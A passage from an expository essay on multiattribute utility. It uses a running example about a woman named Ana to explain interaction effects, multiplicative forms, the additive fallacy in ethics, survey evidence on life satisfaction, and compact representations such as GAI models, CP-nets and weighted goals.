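In other words, a good relationship with Dev adds 4 if Ana's relationship with Ben is going badly and 6 if it is going well, a difference of 2. These numbers are invented, and whether parts of people's lives actually interact this way is an empirical question. Preferring the income gamble that avoids two bad years corresponds to a negative interaction. Ana's interaction would also be negative if each relationship alone were worth 6, since 10 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −2. She would then rather have one relationship go well for certain than take an even chance of both or neither.

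Moving the zero of the utility scale doesn't change the interaction. Doubling every utility doubles the interaction to 4, but it is still a fifth of the difference between the utility of both and the utility of neither.

A sum cannot match all three of Ana's utilities, which are 0 for neither relationship, 4 for one and 10 for both. If it matches 0 and 4, it gives having both a utility of 8 instead of 10. If it matches 0 and 10 and treats the relationships alike, it gives each a utility of 5. It then ranks one relationship for certain, at 5, above a 45 per cent chance of both and a 55 per cent chance of neither, at 4.5. By her own utilities, Ana should take the gamble, because it has an expected utility of 4.5 and one relationship for certain has a utility of 4.

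How one relationship goes changes only how strongly she wants the other to go well. But having a job reverses her decision about moving, because the move adds 4 with a job and takes away 3 without one. The interaction between the job and the move is 10 − 6 − 0 + 3 = 7, but a reversal doesn't need a large interaction. If moving added 1 with a job and took away 1 without one, the interaction would be 2, the same as for the relationships. A sum could still put the four relationship outcomes in the right order, but not the four outcomes for the job and the move.

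### Multiplying instead of adding

If the strength of a preference changes in a regular way, a product can replace the sum. The best-known form carries the names of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Rescale Ana's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that both relationships going well has 1, one alone has 0.4 and neither has 0. Let u₁ be 1 if things are going well with Ben and 0 if they aren't, and let u₂ do the same for Dev. The form is

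1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁)(1 + K·k₂·u₂)

The weight k₁ is the utility of things going well with Ben alone, and k₂ is the same for Dev, so both are 0.4. To find K, put in the outcome where both go well, for which u, u₁ and u₂ are all 1:

1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)² = 1 + 0.8K + 0.16K²

Apart from K = 0, the only solution is K = 0.2/0.16 = 1.25. Multiplying out the original form then gives

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

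The last term is the interaction of 2, converted to the new scale. It is added only when both relationships are going well. Equivalently, when things go well with Ben, the value of things going well with Dev is multiplied by 1 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 1.5, which raises it from 4 to 6 on the old scale.

The form depends on utility independence, which Keeney distinguishes from preferential independence. Ana's ranking of *lotteries* over one aspect must not depend on the levels of the others. With only two levels for each relationship, this requires little more than that she always prefers it to go well, but it requires more when there are levels in between. Suppose that when things are bad with Ben, she finds a so-so relationship with Dev exactly as good as an even chance of a good one or a bad one. Its utility is then 0.2, halfway between 0 and 0.4. The form implies that she will find them equally good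 when things are good with Ben too, which puts the so-so relationship at 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1. If she would then need a better than even chance of a good relationship with Dev to give up the so-so one, the form doesn't fit her.

The same K also has to apply to every pair of aspects. If her relationships with Ben and Dev support each other but her job competes with Dev for her attention, K would have to be positive for the two relationships and negative for her job and her relationship with Dev. The form can't represent her decision about the move either, because the stretching factor has to be positive. It can change the size of a benefit but can't turn it into a loss.

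### Where logarithms mislead

When only the order of outcomes matters, taking the logarithm of a multiplicative utility function turns it into a sum that represents the same ranking, because the logarithm doesn't change the order. Bergstrom's example is 1 + x + y + xy, which doesn't look like a sum of separate terms. But it equals (1 + x)(1 + y), so its logarithm is log(1 + x) + log(1 + y).

The same step gives the wrong answer for Ana's gambles. For her four outcomes, 1 + 1.25u is 1 for neither relationship, 1.5 for either alone and 2.25 for both. The natural logarithms are 0, about 0.41 and about 0.81. They put the outcomes in the right order and add up exactly, since the value for both is twice the value for one. But an even chance of both or neither now averages about 0.41, exactly the same as one for certain. This wrongly makes Ana indifferent between the two options, which removes the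 preference that showed the relationships interact.

Utilities for gambles can be rescaled only by changing their zero and unit, so taking their logarithm is not allowed. Other order-preserving changes can even reverse the sign of the interaction. For example, the values 0, 4, 4 and 10 have an interaction of 2, but their square roots, 0, 2, 2 and about 3.16, have an interaction of about −0.84. An interaction calculated from numbers that represent only an order is therefore meaningless.

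*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) starts from this distinction. Preferential independence among all the aspects guarantees that a sum can represent the order of outcomes, but the utility function for gambles may have a more general form. Someone might rank two-year incomes by their total, which is a sum, but have a utility for gambles equal to the square root of that total. In Fishburn's example, the gamble that risks two bad years would then have an average utility of about 274, while the other gamble would have a utility of about 324 whichever order the incomes came in.

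An additive function that represents a ranking of outcomes that involve no risk need not agree with the utility function derived from choices between gambles. This is easy to miss because the additive function can look like a proper measure of utility. Bergstrom explains that, with continuous aspects, it is unique apart from the unit and the zero of each term, much as utilities from gambles are. He asks what it would mean for the two functions to be the same, and how they could differ.

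### What four outcomes can't show

A small table can hide an interaction for a similar reason. If Ana only ranks the four relationship outcomes, with both relationships best, neither worst and either alone in between, we can assign them utilities of 2, 0 and 1, which form a sum. But other utilities with an interaction of 2 or −2 between her relationships can give the same ranking. Finding a sum that matches the table therefore doesn't show whether her relationships interact when she faces a risk.

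Sometimes we can detect the interaction without a lottery by using another aspect, such as pay. Suppose Ana would give up to $4,000 a year in pay to repair her relationship with Dev if she had fallen out with Ben, but up to $6,000 if she and Ben were getting on well. How she trades pay against her relationship with Dev then depends on her relationship with Ben, so no sum of three separate terms, one for each aspect, can represent her ranking.

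Even if she gave the same answer both times, the two relationships might still interact in her preferences. Under the multiplicative form with pay as a third aspect, getting on well with Ben multiplies the values of pay and of a good relationship with Dev by the same factor, so the amount of money she would give up for a good relationship with Dev doesn't change. We would need to ask her to choose between lotteries to find out whether there is an interaction.

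### Can we redefine the aspects until they add?

A defender of sums could say that these failures come from choosing the wrong aspects. Sometimes this is right. We couldn't write Ana's Saturday table as a sum of what she does and whether Ben releases her. Suppose we instead use how she spends the day and what becomes of the promise:

| How she spends the day | Points | What becomes of the promise | Points |
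|---|---|---|---|
| With Dev | 3 | She keeps it | 2 |
| At work | 1 | Ben releases her | 0 |
| Carrying boxes | 0 | She breaks it | −4 |

If Ben releases her, going to Dev's scores 3, work scores 1 and helping Ben scores 0. If he holds her to the promise, helping him scores 2, going to Dev's scores −1 and work scores −3. These scores give the same order as the original table. The new description also assumes that the penalty for breaking the promise is the same whether she goes to Dev's or to work, which could be false. Her choices between gambles could show that she minds breaking it for one more than for the other.

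We can try this with the move as well. Perhaps Ana dislikes depending on Dev for money, which she would have to do if she moved without a job. Her utility then starts at 3, gains 4 for living near Dev, gains 3 for having a job and loses 7 for depending on him. Moving with a job scores 10, staying with one scores 6, staying without one scores 3 and moving without one scores 0. All four utilities match, and the penalty for dependence replaces the interaction of 7.

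As with the last apple, the finer description is useful only if it lets us predict something else, such as that Ana would also hate Dev paying her rent if she didn't move. If "depending on Dev" means only "having moved without a job", the penalty is just another name for the interaction. Similarly, we could add 2 points for "both relationships going well" to the 4 for each, but nobody can change whether both are going well without changing at least one of them. If the extra value comes from evenings that the three of them spend together, we can consider it separately by asking Ana how she would feel if both relationships were going well but Ben and Dev refused to meet.

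The theorems about sums don't justify a separate term for an aspect that merely restates a combination of others. In Bergstrom's version, every level of one group of aspects must be possible with every level of the rest. *The Separability Theorems* (2017) warns that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. An assumption that all combinations are possible certainly fails if "both relationships are going well" is treated as a separate aspect, because both can't be going well while one of them is going badly.

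Unless we limit how aspects can be redefined, any utility function can be written as a sum, because we could treat the whole outcome as a single aspect and the sum would have one term. That term would need a number for every outcome, so we would again need the 10 billion numbers in Fishburn's example.

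## Do the parts of a life in fact interact?

Ana's job and her move to Dev's city interact because of the four numbers we made up for the example. We need both ethics and surveys to study whether the things real people value interact in this way.

### The whole and its parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He calls a whole "organic" if the two differ. His example is awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or perhaps no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone doesn't seem to have much value either, since people can be aware of dull things. But Moore thinks that awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable, far more than the two parts would suggest. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*,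 gives more everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

Moore adds that a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. If so, each of Ana's relationships is worth 4 when it goes well, whatever happens to the other, and the extra 2 belongs to the combination. Someone else might say that a good relationship with Dev is worth 6 when things are going well with Ben. Both descriptions give the same utilities, so we don't have to choose between them to record her preferences.

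Moore also distinguishes a part of something good from a means to it. Suppose Ana would become irritable and quarrel with Dev if she lost her job. The job is then a means to a good relationship, and a sum can handle this because the term for the relationship falls when they quarrel. The job and the relationship would interact only if having the job changed how much the same relationship was worth to her. When people say that everything in life is connected, they may mean that one thing causes another, which is no objection to a sum.

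### The additive fallacy

*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticises a common kind of moral argument for assuming that the moral factors in a case add up. The best-known example comes from James Rachels, who argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing to help. Neither man seems worse, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either.

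We can set out the objection in steps:

1. The argument finds that a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases, and infers that it makes no difference in others.
2. This inference works only if the factor makes the same difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike.
3. It would do so if the moral value of a case were a sum of separate contributions, one for each factor.
4. But factors can combine in other ways. One may multiply another, or cancel it.
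5. So the drowning cases don't show that killing is never worse than letting die.

Promises show why the fourth step is plausible. If Ben has released Ana from a promise, her spending Saturday with Dev is no worse than if she had never made it. It would be absurd to infer from this that promises never matter. Inequality may be similar. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses Derek Parfit's claim that inequality is a bad feature of a certain outcome but doesn't make the outcome worse, because it arises only from the existence of extra people.

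A defender could redefine the factors, as we did for Ana's Saturday, and count only promises that are still in force. This sometimes works. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous but worse if she is vicious. Suppose the values are 6 for virtuous and happy, 4 for virtuous and unhappy, 2 for vicious and unhappy, and 0 for vicious and happy. Adding a term for virtue to a term for happiness can't produce these values. The philosopher Graham Oddie replaces happiness with getting what one deserves. All four values then follow from giving 4 points for being virtuous and 2 for getting what one deserves.

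Ana's utilities for her relationships can't be written as the sum of separate values for any two yes-or-no factors. Such a sum is possible only if the four outcomes can be split into two pairs with equal totals. The Kantian values can be split this way, into 6 + 0 and 4 + 2, but Ana's utilities of 10, 4, 4 and 0 can't.

Brown defends additivity more radically. He thinks its supposed counterexamples count some parts twice. On his account, the parts of a statement are the weaker statements it implies, so "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" share the part "she is virtuous or happy". Adding the values of statements that share parts leads to absurd results. "She is happy and she is happy" would be worth twice as much as "she is happy", but they are the same statement, so its value would have to be zero.

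Brown therefore adds only parts that don't overlap. The smallest of these each rule out a single outcome. For Ana's relationships, they could have these values:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| It is not the case that both are going well | −4 |
| It is not the case that only the one with Ben is | 2 |
| It is not the case that only the one with Dev is | 2 |
| It is not the case that neither is | 6 |

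If both relationships are going well, the last three statements are true, and their values add up to 10. If only one is going well, the total is −4 + 2 + 6 = 4, and if neither is, it is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0. Brown proves that we can work backwards in this way from any values of the whole outcomes.

This defends additivity but not Rachels's argument, because killing could still make a difference in one pair of cases and none in another. Brown suggests calling the mistake the "Naive Additive Fallacy". His sum also doesn't shorten Ana's utility function, because it needs one number for each outcome, as a table does. Nobody could guess the −4 without knowing how she values the outcomes. Brown accepts that such parts have no practical importance, since they can't occur on their own.

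A more modest defence is that a pair of cases provides evidence, not proof. If a factor makes the same difference in many varied pairs, we have some reason to expect it to do so in the next pair, but one pair of drownings provides little evidence for this.

### Release, betrayal and illness

Duties to friends and partners seem especially likely to interact with other facts, because one event can change the significance of many of those facts. The simplest case is release from a promise, which changes only the penalty for breaking it.

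A betrayal can change how several other considerations count. Suppose Ana learns that Ben, her friend of twenty years, has been repeating her confidences to her manager. She may now give his need for help no more weight than a stranger's, and feel free to ignore a promise she would otherwise have kept. Their friendship used to make helping him more important to her, but now it makes what he did worse. If so, their shared history adds to the value of an outcome in which Ben is loyal and subtracts from the value of one in which he isn't, so a term that depends only on their history can't represent its effect.

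Illness is harder to classify. If Dev is in hospital, Ana will probably stay with him and break her promise to Ben, but she could do so without any interaction. Breaking the promise may lower her utility by 70 as it always does, while being with Dev is now worth 200, and the two values are simply added. There is an interaction only if the illness also changes the penalty, perhaps from 70 to 20 because Ben would release her if he knew. She would stay with Dev in both cases, but the smaller penalty might affect how much trouble she takes to find Ben another helper, or whether she thinks she owes him an apology.

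These examples show that a coherent person could have such preferences. They can't show how common or how strong the interactions are.

### What surveys of satisfaction find

Researchers have long asked people how satisfied they are with their work, health, family and so on, and related the answers to satisfaction with life as a whole. Most have assumed that overall satisfaction is a weighted sum of satisfaction with each part. For example, *The determinants of life satisfaction among Chilean workers* reports that family life, leisure, health and work have larger effects than money and privacy. A ranking like this reflects average weights, but doesn't show whether the weight of work changes when someone's family life goes badly.

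The economist Mariano Rojas tested the assumption with data from Mexico. *Well-being and the Complexity of Poverty* (Rojas, 2004) describes a survey of Mexico City and five central and southern states in late 2001, which produced 1,540 usable questionnaires. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists 1,535 respondents for his 2006 analysis of life domains, and 579 for the result that covers all seven: health, economic situation, job, family, friendship, personal life and community.

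In 2006 Rojas compared a sum with two logarithmic forms and a form called constant elasticity of substitution, in which how easily one domain can make up for another is estimated from the data. Suppose someone scores 8 for family and 2 for work, with equal weights. Depending on the setting, this form can give 5, the average of the two scores, or 3.2, or, at the limit, 2, the lower score. He found that the sum fitted the Mexican data about as well as the alternatives. He still preferred the more flexible form for understanding satisfaction, because a sum fixes in advance how domains substitute for each other.

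A 2005 survey of secondary-school pupils in Catalonia found an interaction. The analysis covered 4,670 pupils, aged 11 to 17, who rated their lives as a whole and ten aspects of them from 0 to 10. It grouped the aspects into four dimensions and compared three models: a sum, Rojas's flexible form, and a model with squares of the dimensions and products of each pair. The model with products fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra terms.

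The interaction was small, however. Satisfaction with health, living standards and achievements mattered slightly more to pupils who were also satisfied with their knowledge and leisure. On a standardised scale, the interaction was 0.05, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for the separate effects of the three dimensions that mattered. None of the other five pairs showed a clear interaction.

Even this result depended on how the researchers treated the top of the scale. Many pupils answered 10, and some might have gone higher if they could. This ceiling can make a straight line look curved. The researchers found a negative interaction when they ignored the ceiling, but it disappeared once they allowed for it.

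More flexible models can also fit quirks of the people in a sample. In a survey with 22,200 responses from children aged 7 to 15 in 20 countries or territories, a machine-learning model explained more of the variation in the full sample than a sum did. But the sum better predicted the answers of children left out of the fitting.

Failing to find interactions isn't strong evidence that there are none. Margolis (2026) explains that testing for them thoroughly takes a large sample and many predictors of well-being. Even twelve domains form 66 pairs. *The effects of satisfaction with different domains of life* examines the related question of whether the same domain matters more to some people than to others. Its estimates for individuals had a reliability of only about 0.30, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect, and they had no convincing relationship with age, gender, personality or how important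 people said the domain was.

### Why a rating is not a preference

These results are only indirect evidence about preferences, because what people prefer can differ from what satisfies them. Ana may keep her promise to Ben knowing that she will enjoy the day less and feel no better afterwards. If Ben betrays her and she never finds out, her satisfaction stays the same, even though she would strongly prefer that he hadn't. Rojas adds that people can misjudge how much different things affect their well-being, so they may not choose what would satisfy them most.

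The ratings may also already reflect the interactions. If Ana loses her job and finds depending on Dev humiliating, she may rate both her work and her relationship lower. The sum of the two ratings could then predict her overall satisfaction well, even though the job and the relationship interact in her preferences.

*Beyond Hedonism* (2022) points out that two equally satisfied people may choose different numbers on a rating scale, and that some people see their whole lives in an overly positive light. Both tendencies make ratings of different domains rise and fall together. The ratings also need not measure utility. A step from 7 to 8 may mean more than a step from 8 to 9, so an interaction between ratings may come from the scale alone, as it may with numbers that represent only an order.

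Finally, most of these surveys compare different people at one time, whereas a utility function describes one person across different possible outcomes. Following people over time would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the parts of a life interact. *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction*, a meta-analysis of 98 samples with 252,647 participants, found moderate to strong correlations between the two kinds of satisfaction. The estimated effects of each on the other over time depended on the statistical model, particularly on whether it allowed for stable differences between people.

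### Why simple sums predict so well

The success of sums in these surveys fits a broader finding. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed weighted sums whose weights were not fitted to data, such as sums that weight every factor equally. These sums often predicted outcomes, including students' later grades, better than experts with the same information. If such crude sums work so well, we may wonder whether interactions matter at all.

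Sums tend to approximate a utility function well when more of each factor is better whatever the levels of the others. Suppose Ana rates her work, her friendship with Ben and her life with Dev from 1 to 6, as x, y and z, and her utility is xy + yz + xz. Every term in this function is an interaction. Yet an extra point for work always raises her utility, by 2 if the other two ratings are at their lowest, by 12 if they are at their highest, and by 7 on average. If all 216 combinations of ratings are equally likely, the sum x + y + z has a correlation of 0.97 with her utility.

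The total is a poor guide outside that range. Suppose the ratings could go down to 0 and up to 19. Three ratings of 6 have a total of 18 and a utility of 108. A rating of 19 for work and 0 for both relationships has a total of 19 and a utility of 0. Someone who used the total to choose for Ana would prefer the second life. They would not have found the mistake by checking the original data, which contained no life with a 19 or a 0. A search for the highest total is likely to end up at such lives, since it favours whatever is easiest to increase.

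A sum can also fail in ordinary cases if the effect of one factor changes direction depending on another, as the effect of moving to Dev's city does for Ana. Her utilities for moving and staying were 10 and 6 with a job, and 0 and 3 without one. The closest-fitting sum gives 8.25 and 7.75 with a job, and 1.75 and 1.25 without one. Its correlation with her utilities is 0.88, which is high by survey standards, but the sum ranks moving above staying even if she loses her job. Most of the variation in her utilities comes from whether she has a job, which she doesn't control. The sum predicts that effect well, but it gets the smaller difference between moving and staying wrong, and she has to decide between those two.

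### The lowest of a hundred

Even if raising any factor never lowers a person's utility, the sum of the factors may predict her utility poorly when there are many of them. Suppose her utility equals the lowest of several factors, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With two factors, the sum has a correlation of 0.87 with her utility. With a hundred, the correlation is only 0.17, because the lowest factor is hard to infer from the sum.

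Stuart Armstrong, who researches how machines could learn human values, uses a utility function of this kind, with a hundred components, to show what can happen if we leave one out. Suppose we know that utility equals the lowest component, but we have listed only 99 of the hundred. In randomly chosen cases, our function is exactly right 99 times out of 100, because it is wrong only when the missing component is the lowest.

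Suppose we use the same function to divide 100 units of effort, where each unit raises one component from 0 to 1 and fractions count in proportion. Sharing the effort equally among all hundred components gives a utility of 1. But our function omits one component, so we maximize it by moving that component's unit to the other 99, which raises each of them to about 1.01. The function's value rises by 1 per cent, while the true utility falls to 0.

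If utility were the sum of the hundred components, the same omission would do no harm here, because every way of dividing the effort gives a total of 100. If the components could not go above 1, the omission could lower utility by at most one point out of a hundred. How much damage a missing term can do depends on how the terms combine, and accurate predictions in ordinary cases don't show how they combine.

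## How can interactions be recorded without a number for every case?

Suppose Ana cares about ten yes-or-no aspects of her life, such as whether she has a job and whether she lives in Dev's city. The answers can combine in 2¹⁰ ways, so a full table of her utilities has 1,024 entries. A sum needs only a weight for each aspect and a constant for the outcome in which every answer is no, which makes 11 numbers, but it leaves out interactions. Ten aspects form 45 pairs, so adding a weight for each pair brings the total to 56 numbers and covers every interaction between two aspects.

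Some interactions involve more than two aspects. Ana's utilities for moving to Dev's city and for staying were 10 and 6 with a job, and 0 and 3 without one, perhaps because she would hate to depend on Dev for money. If that is the reason, savings should protect her as well as a job does. Suppose savings add 1 to her utility wherever she lives, and she depends on Dev only if she moves with neither a job nor savings:

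| | Moves | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 11 | 7 |
| Job, no savings | 10 | 6 |
| Savings, no job | 8 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 |

### From a table to weights

We can turn these eight utilities into weights by starting from the outcome in which all three answers are no, and working up:

- If Ana stays with no job and no savings, her utility is 3. This is the constant.
- A job alone raises her utility to 6, so its weight is 3. Savings alone raise it to 4, so their weight is 1. Moving alone lowers it to 0, so its weight is −3.
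- The weight of a pair is whatever the constant and the single weights leave unexplained. Moving with a job has a utility of 10, but 3 + 3 − 3 is only 3, so this pair gets 7. Moving with savings also gets 7. A job and savings together get 0, because 3 + 3 + 1 already gives the right utility of 7.
- With all three, the weights so far add up to 18, but her utility is 11. The three together therefore get −7.

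The last weight is negative because a job or savings alone would keep Ana from depending on Dev, and adding the two pair weights counts that benefit twice.

In general, the weight on a group S of aspects is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(T)

The sum runs over every group T contained in S, including the empty group and S itself. |S| is the number of aspects in S, and u(T) is the utility of the outcome in which the answer is yes for exactly the aspects in T. For two aspects, the formula gives the interaction we calculated earlier from four outcomes. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) proves that, for any given table, only one set of weights reproduces it.

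So far this doesn't reduce how many numbers are needed, since eight utilities become eight weights, and 1,024 utilities become 1,024 weights. The weights are more compact only if most of them are zero. For instance, if no interaction among Ana's ten aspects involves more than three of them, 176 weights are enough.

An interaction among many aspects can sometimes be recorded with few weights. If a person's utility is 1 when the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about an outcome are all yes, and 0 otherwise, only one weight differs from zero. But suppose she has invited ten friends to her birthday and wants at least one to come. Each friend then gets a weight of 1, each pair −1, each group of three 1, and so on, which makes 1,023 weights. If we record who stays away instead of who comes, we need only two numbers, a constant of 1 and a weight of −1 on all ten staying away. The number of weights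 therefore depends partly on which answer we count as "yes".

### Overlapping groups

A person's aspects may fall into small groups that interact internally and overlap only here and there. Ana's ten aspects might form four groups of three:

| Group | Why its members interact |
|---|---|
| Has a job; has savings; lives in Dev's city | She hates depending on Dev for money |
| Lives in Dev's city; gets on well with Dev; gets on well with Ben | Living near Dev is worth more if they get on, and leaving Ben behind costs more if they are close |
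| Gets on well with Ben; Ben holds her to a promise; she helps him | Breaking a promise to a close friend is worse |
| Has free weekends; is healthy; has a football team | Free weekends are worth more if she can play |

Each group gets a table with 2³ = 8 entries, and her utility is the sum of one entry from each table. The four tables need at most 32 entries in total, instead of 1,024. They are slightly redundant, because two aspects appear twice and each table has its own constant. Written as weights, the same function needs 27 numbers, which are a constant and one weight for each of the 10 single aspects, 12 pairs and 4 groups of three.

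In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (1995) prove that Ana's utility function is a sum of tables for the groups if and only if her preferences meet a condition they call generalised additive independence. She must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every combination of answers within each group has the same probability in both. This extends the condition for an ordinary sum from single aspects to overlapping groups.

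For example, suppose Ana lives in Dev's city and a coin toss decides whether she has a job and whether she gets on well with him. In the first lottery she gets both or neither, and in the second she gets exactly one. Everything else is fixed. The job and the relationship belong to different groups, so each group has the same probabilities in both lotteries. If she prefers the second lottery, the four groups are wrong, and at least one table needs more entries.

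The proof treats each group as a single aspect with eight levels. Some combinations of levels are then impossible, since Ana can't live in Dev's city in one table and not in another. Fishburn had already proved a theorem about sums that allows for impossible combinations, and Bacchus and Grove apply it.

### Finding the groups and filling in the tables

Bacchus and Grove think it is probably unreasonable to look for such groups directly. They suggest starting with simpler questions about one pair of aspects at a time. If the other eight answers are fixed, does Ana care whether she has a job and a football team together, or only how likely each of them is? If she cares only how likely each is, whatever the other eight answers are, no table needs to contain both. A lemma in the paper guarantees that if one sum of tables never puts one pair in the same table, and another sum never does so for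 a different pair, some sum keeps both pairs apart, so the results for separate pairs can be combined.

We can then draw a network with a line between every two aspects that Ana cares about in combination. Each group is a set of aspects that are all connected to each other, with no other aspect connected to all of them. Her network connects 12 of the 45 pairs. Strictly, she would have to consider each pair under all 256 combinations of the remaining answers, so in practice she would rely on a general sense of which parts of her life affect each other's worth.

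The network can fail to show a simple structure. If every pair of Ana's aspects interacts but no larger group does, the network has a line between every two aspects. It then suggests a single table of 1,024 entries, although 55 weights and a constant are enough. Bacchus and Grove give the smallest example, a sum of three tables, one for each pair of three aspects. If large groups do interact, overlapping tables reduce the number of entries only slightly.

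Filling in the tables is also harder than it looks, because utility can "flow" from one table to another through an aspect they share, as *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains. Living in Dev's city appears in two of Ana's groups. If we subtract 5 from every entry for living there in the first table and add 5 to every such entry in the second, her total utilities don't change. But if the first table started with the utilities above, its entry for moving with a job and no savings is now 5 and its entry for staying is 6, as if she would rather stay.

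The entries of one table therefore don't show what Ana prefers. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas, 2012) proposes measuring each table between its own best and worst combinations under stated conditions. Its procedure fills in the tables using only "local" questions, so she never has to imagine and compare whole lives.

### Preferences with conditions and no numbers

Ana may find it easier to say what she prefers in which circumstances than to give numbers. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records only such statements. For each aspect of an outcome, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, ask a person which other aspects affect her preference, and then how she ranks the options for that aspect under each combination of the others she named. Each statement applies all else being equal, so it compares only outcomes that differ in that one aspect.

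Ana's original table for Saturday gives these statements:

- If Ben holds me to my promise, I prefer helping him to seeing Dev, and seeing Dev to the shift.
- If Ben released me, I prefer seeing Dev to the shift, and the shift to helping Ben.
- If I help Ben, I would rather he had held me to the promise. If I do anything else, I would rather he had released me.

The first two statements are the instructions we derived from the table earlier. To compare two outcomes, we look for a chain of steps from one to the other, each of which changes one aspect for the better. For example, working the shift after breaking her promise is worse than working it after a release, which is worse than a free day with Dev. Chains like this settle 10 of the 15 comparisons between her six outcomes. A free day with Dev and a kept promise to Ben still can't be compared, because no such chain connects them.

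A CP-net also suits duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty, and *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses it for these. Suppose Ana prefers keeping her promise to breaking it. If she keeps it, she would rather not apologise, since there is nothing to apologise for. If she breaks it, she would rather apologise. These three statements rank all four outcomes:

1. She keeps the promise and doesn't apologise.
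2. She keeps it and apologises anyway.
3. She breaks it and apologises.
4. She breaks it and doesn't apologise.

Breaking the promise ranks as worse than getting the apology wrong, although Ana never compared the two. Boutilier and colleagues find this somewhat surprising. The ranking follows from reading each of her preferences as holding "all else being equal". When her preference about one aspect depends on a second aspect, this reading gives the second priority over the first.

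The priority doesn't always settle every comparison. Suppose Ana would also rather bring a present if she apologises, but not if she doesn't. There are now eight outcomes and 28 comparisons, and the statements settle all but one. They don't determine whether it is worse to break the promise, apologise and bring a present, or to keep the promise and apologise needlessly without a present. The first outcome fails on the most important aspect and the second fails on two lesser ones, and the format has no way to weigh these failures against each other.

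The gaps are much larger when aspects don't depend on each other. If Ana prefers yes to no on each of ten unconnected aspects, ten short statements record this. But they rank one outcome above another only if the first is at least as good on every aspect, which is true of about 11 per cent of pairs. They don't determine, for example, how much pay would make up for a lost weekend. Boutilier and colleagues also don't cover risk, so a CP-net doesn't rank gambles.

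### The cost of comparing two outcomes

If the dependencies contain no loops, we can easily find the best outcome by starting with the aspects that depend on nothing and working down, choosing the preferred level each time. Comparing two outcomes can be much harder, because a chain of improvements may have to change an aspect, change others that depend on it, and then change it back.

For yes-or-no aspects, Boutilier and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the shape of the network. If each aspect depends on at most one other, the work grows with the square of the number of aspects. The problem becomes NP-complete once aspects can depend on several others, even if at most one path of dependence leads from any aspect to another. No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-complete problem. The problem is still manageable for an intermediate class of networks, in which the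 lines form no closed circuit even if we ignore their direction, as long as each aspect depends on only a few others.

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that the problem is PSPACE-complete when there are loops. Computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still. Checking whether the statements contradict each other is also PSPACE-complete. Statements can be contradictory even if each sounds harmless. Suppose Ana would rather Ben went to a party if she goes, and stayed at home if she stays at home. But she would rather stay at home if he goes, and go if he doesn't. Starting with both of them at the party, she would rather be at home, then she would rather he left too, then she would rather go back, and then she would rather he joined her, so a series of improvements returns them to where they began.

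We can't simply forbid loops, since Ana's Saturday has one. Her preference about what to do depends on whether Ben releases her, and her preference about the release depends on what she does. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, and who wants meat with red wine and fish with white. These preferences are consistent, but no network without loops represents them. Boutilier and colleagues, however, found it difficult to think of reasonable examples of loops in most areas they worked on. They point out that we can often remove a loop by merging its aspects into one, though the merged aspect then needs a longer list of levels.

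Adding numbers to a CP-net restores the missing trade-offs. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) add small tables of utilities to the network. They report that this makes it very efficient to compare outcomes and find the best one.

### Rules with weights

Rules and utilities can also share a single format. Uckelman and colleagues study weighted goals, each of which is a logical formula with a number attached. The formula uses "and", "or" and "not" to describe a condition, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the numbers whose conditions it meets. Ana's utilities for the move take five goals:

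| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Always | 3 |
| She has a job | 3 |
| She has savings | 1 |
| She lives in Dev's city | 4 |
| She lives in Dev's city and has no job and no savings | −7 |

These goals reproduce all eight utilities. The expansion needed seven nonzero numbers because it had to express "no job and no savings" using only conditions without "not". The goals are also easier to read, since the −7 is again the penalty for depending on Dev.

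A rule about promises takes the same form. "Ben holds her to a promise, and she doesn't help him" might have a weight of −70. In the expansion, this becomes −70 for being held to a promise and +70 for being held to it and helping, so the rule is an interaction between two aspects. If Ana makes an exception for days when Dev is in hospital, the rule becomes an interaction among three aspects.

Uckelman and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If no condition mentions more than k aspects, the goals can express exactly those utility functions whose interactions involve at most k aspects. So if Ana follows many simple rules, each involving two aspects, 55 weights and a constant are enough to describe her preferences, however many rules there are.

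Because the weights add up, an absolute rule generally needs a different way of combining goals, such as ranking outcomes by the most important goal they violate. Uckelman and colleagues mention this option, but it only orders the outcomes and doesn't assign each one a utility.

The format also lets us write one utility function in several ways. For example, we could record Ana's utilities for the move with one goal for each outcome that has a utility above zero. Those goals would look nothing like the five above, so we can't tell from the weights alone which rules she has in mind.

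### What is proved about length

The logical words allowed in a list of weighted goals affect how long it must be. Uckelman and colleagues count one format as more compact than a second only if the first is never much longer and, for some preferences, the second's length grows faster than any fixed power of the first's. The table gives four of their examples, using Ana's concerns.

| What Ana wants | Short version | Restricted version |
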